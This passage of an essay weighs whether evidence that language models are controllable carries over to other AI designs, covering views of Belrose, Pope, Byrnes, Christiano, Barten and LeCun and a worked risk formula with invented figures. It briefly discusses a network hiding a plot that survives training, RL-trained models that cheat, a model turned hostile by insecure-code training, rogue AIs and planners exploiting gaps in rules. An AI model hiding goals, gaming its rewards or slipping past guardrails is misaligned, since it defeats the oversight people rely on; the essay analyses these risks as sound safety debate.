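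| Each generation of AI helps to control the next | A trustworthy generation that can understand its successor | Doubtful |

Belrose is right that several of these arguments do not require a language model. But the argument about plots has a gap even for an ordinary network. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the training score. If a circuit stays inactive on every training example, its gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change it, unless the network also uses those weights for something else. A plot that made the system behave well during training would improve the score.

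Byrnes adds that people can keep a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts. He suspects this is because RL systems mainly edit their desires by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of a situation towards the reward that followed plus the value of the next situation. This kind of learning does little to change a desire about a situation that never comes up. Large RL systems usually combine it with gradient descent, though, so this differs less from current training than it sounds.

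Belrose replies that researchers can experiment on a learning AI by letting it continue to learn in many test environments and observing the results. This would help, and a digital mind is easier to copy and reset than a person. But the researchers would be testing ways the system might develop, and the deployed copy might learn something that no test copy did.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having a network's weights is not the same as understanding them, and that first scientific theories often fail under stress. Pope replied that understanding is unnecessary because an optimiser can improve a network that nobody understands. This is true, but optimisation controls only the measured score, not what its designers left out of it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is white-box optimisation, and it has produced both skilled mathematicians and models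 that cheat. The lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests still support Pope and Belrose's view that developers can shape behaviour quite precisely when they try.

Byrnes's other objection is that even if controlling AI were easy, some people would deliberately build AIs that strongly wanted something, for profit, for a cause or out of curiosity. This objection does not depend on network design. Belrose answered that decent people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, and that decent AIs could do the same to rogue ones. His answer depends on the decent AIs staying at least as powerful as the rogue ones, which a sudden advance like the one Byrnes predicts could prevent.

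### Christiano's case for studying current methods

A researcher can expect a new paradigm and still have good reasons to study the present one. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Paul Christiano (2016) argued for studying "prosaic" AGI, which would come from known methods without new insights into how intelligence works. He put the chance of such an AGI at more than 10%. He also thought that a different kind of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, so work on them would be useful even to someone sure that at least one qualitative change was coming.

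Christiano set a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn the details. If several designs are possible and each needs its own solution, the speed-up from knowing the design in advance is at most

1 ÷ (probability of the most likely design).

If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the one used, waiting to find out which design is used could make each hour of research at most four times as useful as working on the most likely one now, but researchers would have fewer hours left.

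Timing strengthens the argument. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Known methods are also more likely to produce AGI if it comes soon. Suppose there is a 30% chance of early arrival, in which case known methods have a 50% chance of being responsible, and a 70% chance of late arrival, in which case they have a 10% chance. Their overall probability is 22%. Counting the early case ten times as heavily raises their share of the total importance to

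(0.3 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 10 + 0.7) = 42%.

In 2016, Christiano expected RL to lead to prosaic AGI, and transformers did not exist yet. In 2017, he and several colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgements about which behaviour was better. Developers later used the same approach, RL from human feedback, to turn language models into assistants. This is good evidence that alignment research can remain useful when the methods for building AI change.

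A technique carried over, and developers had to check that it worked in its new setting. Christiano never argued that mild behaviour would carry over. He was pessimistic about a world run by powerful RL systems, such as automated companies that maximise profit while manipulating people and influencing governments. His argument is therefore a reason to study current models, not to relax about future ones.

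### Barten's reasons for worrying less

Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, wrote in 2025 that he had become less afraid of losing control of agents based on language models. He gave five reasons:

- Their intelligence seemed to level off at about that of a smart human.
- They could not easily improve themselves, since a new base model takes weeks or months to train and needs enormous resources.
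- Progress would therefore stay fairly slow.
- The companies no longer planned to build a benevolent AI that would take over, and were trying to build AI that would not.
- Because language models imitate people, a criminal who wanted one capable of a takeover would hopefully have to pretrain it from scratch.

Barten said he could infer nothing from this about the risk from other designs or from greatly improved language models. His worry shifted to those designs, and he still wanted more regulation to reduce the risk of extinction.

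Two of his reasons look weaker now. Few smart humans could have contributed as much to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Claude did, and in OpenAI's data, pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in previous years. His hope about criminals also conflicts with experiments in which a little extra training on insecure code made a model say that it wanted to harm people. Wanting to do harm is much less than being able to take over, but people can evidently change a model's character without training a new one from scratch.

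A commenter complained that Barten's reassurance is too easy to defend because it excludes greatly improved language models, and any dangerous model could count as greatly improved. Barten's reasons are still useful if readers treat them as claims about the models of 2025.

### What follows if language models are a dead end

Many people believe both that language models are too limited to be dangerous and that they will never lead to AGI. If the second belief is true, the first is nearly irrelevant to the danger from AGI, because the harmlessness of language models is little evidence about a different kind of system. The second belief may be a good reason to expect AGI later, but it is no reason to expect AGI to be safer.

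The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun is the best-known person who doubts language models but still expects human-level AI. In January 2026 he warned that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a "dead end", according to a notice from NYU Courant (2026), the mathematics institute at New York University, where he is a professor. The technology site The Decoder reports that he thinks language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan. He expected human-level AI within five to ten years, probably through other designs, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

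LeCun avoids the contradiction by making a separate argument about later systems. He wants them to be "objective-driven", with goals and guardrails that engineers write in. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said such systems should be safe by design, whereas developers try to make language models safe by fine-tuning.

Suppose a kitchen robot's objective is to fetch a cup, and a guardrail forbids it to come within 50 cm of a child. It considers a 20-second plan that passes 10 cm from a child and a 30-second plan that stays a metre away. It rejects the faster plan before it moves. Because the robot checks every plan against the rule, its compliance doesn't depend on a habit that further training could weaken.

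This design has advantages over fine-tuning, but it can still fail in two ways. The robot's world model may fail to predict that the child will run towards it. Or the plan may cause a harm that no rule mentions, such as leaving a pan of boiling water at the edge of a table. Robots and game-playing programs have repeatedly found such gaps in their designers' instructions, and a more capable planner would find more of them because it would search more plans. LeCun compares making these systems safe to making airplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. But airplane engineers learned a great deal from crashes, and that method works only if the early failures leave people alive to learn from them.

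LeCun also accepts the first step of the classic argument for AI risk, that people will build goal-directed systems, since he proposes to build them deliberately. His reassurance about AGI therefore depends on the guardrails alone, and the harmlessness of chatbots can't support it.

Several of the people in this dispute agree about language models and disagree about what comes next:

| Writer | Will language models lead to AGI? | Danger from language models | Danger from a different design |
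|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | No | Very low, apart from misuse | Very high |
| Byrnes | No | Fairly low so far, but rising with more RL | Very high |
| Barten | Perhaps to about smart human level | Low | Higher, and now a large part of his worry |
| LeCun | No | No existential threat at present | Low, if engineers build in guardrails |

They disagree about a system that nobody has built, and better measurements of chatbots would do little to resolve that disagreement.

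### Putting the dispute into an estimate

People who are unsure which design will lead to powerful AI can estimate the risk under each design separately and weight it by the design's probability:

total risk = P(language model) × risk from language models + P(other design) × risk from other designs.

Here are some invented figures. Someone gives a 60% chance that the first AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will be a language model, with a 2% risk, and a 40% chance that it will be something else, with a 15% risk. The total is

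0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 1.2% + 6% = 7.2%.

The other designs account for five sixths of this, though they are the less likely case. Changing one figure at a time has these effects:

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.2% |
| Risk from language models falls from 2% to zero | 6.0% |
| Risk from language models doubles to 4% | 8.4% |
| Risk from other designs halves to 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Risk from other designs doubles to 30% | 13.2% |
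| Chance that it is a language model rises from 60% to 80% | 4.6% |
| Chance that it is a language model falls from 60% to 40% | 9.8% |

Even proof that language models were perfectly safe would lower this person's estimate by only 1.2 percentage points. The estimate depends most on the risk from other designs, then on the probability of each design. Further evidence about language models would matter more to someone who was 95% sure that they would lead to AGI.

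The carry-over premise can be included too. Suppose the same person began with a 15% risk for every design, and studies of language models lowered it to 2% for those models. If the findings have a chance *t* of applying fully to other designs, and otherwise don't apply at all, the risk from other designs is

*t* × 2% + (1 − *t*) × 15%.

The total is 7.2% when *t* is zero, as before, but falls to 4.6% when *t* is 50% and to 2% when *t* is 100%. Ruthenis would put *t* near zero, while Belrose would put it much higher for any design that learns by gradient descent.

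One discovery can also change two of the figures. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that AGI will be a language model, with a 5% risk, and a 20% chance that it will have another design, with a 15% risk, for a total risk of 7%. A study then shows that language models are mild because they can't plan for themselves. The person lowers the risk from language models to 2%, but also decides that AGI is more likely to need another design, and so lowers the chance that it will be a language model to 60%. The total risk is now 7.2%, slightly higher than before the study.

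The formula also assumes that only the first powerful design matters. If language models became powerful first and a brain-like AGI followed, people would have to survive both. With risks of 2% and 15%, the chance of surviving both is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 83%, so the risk from the two together is nearly 17%. The combined risk would be lower if safe language models helped control the brain-like AGI, as Pope and Belrose expect.

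Researchers can learn something about *t* now, even though nobody can measure the risk from a design that doesn't exist. They could try a safety method that works for language models on small agents trained by RL without any human text. If the method failed there, it would be unwise to rely on it for the kind of AI that Byrnes expects.
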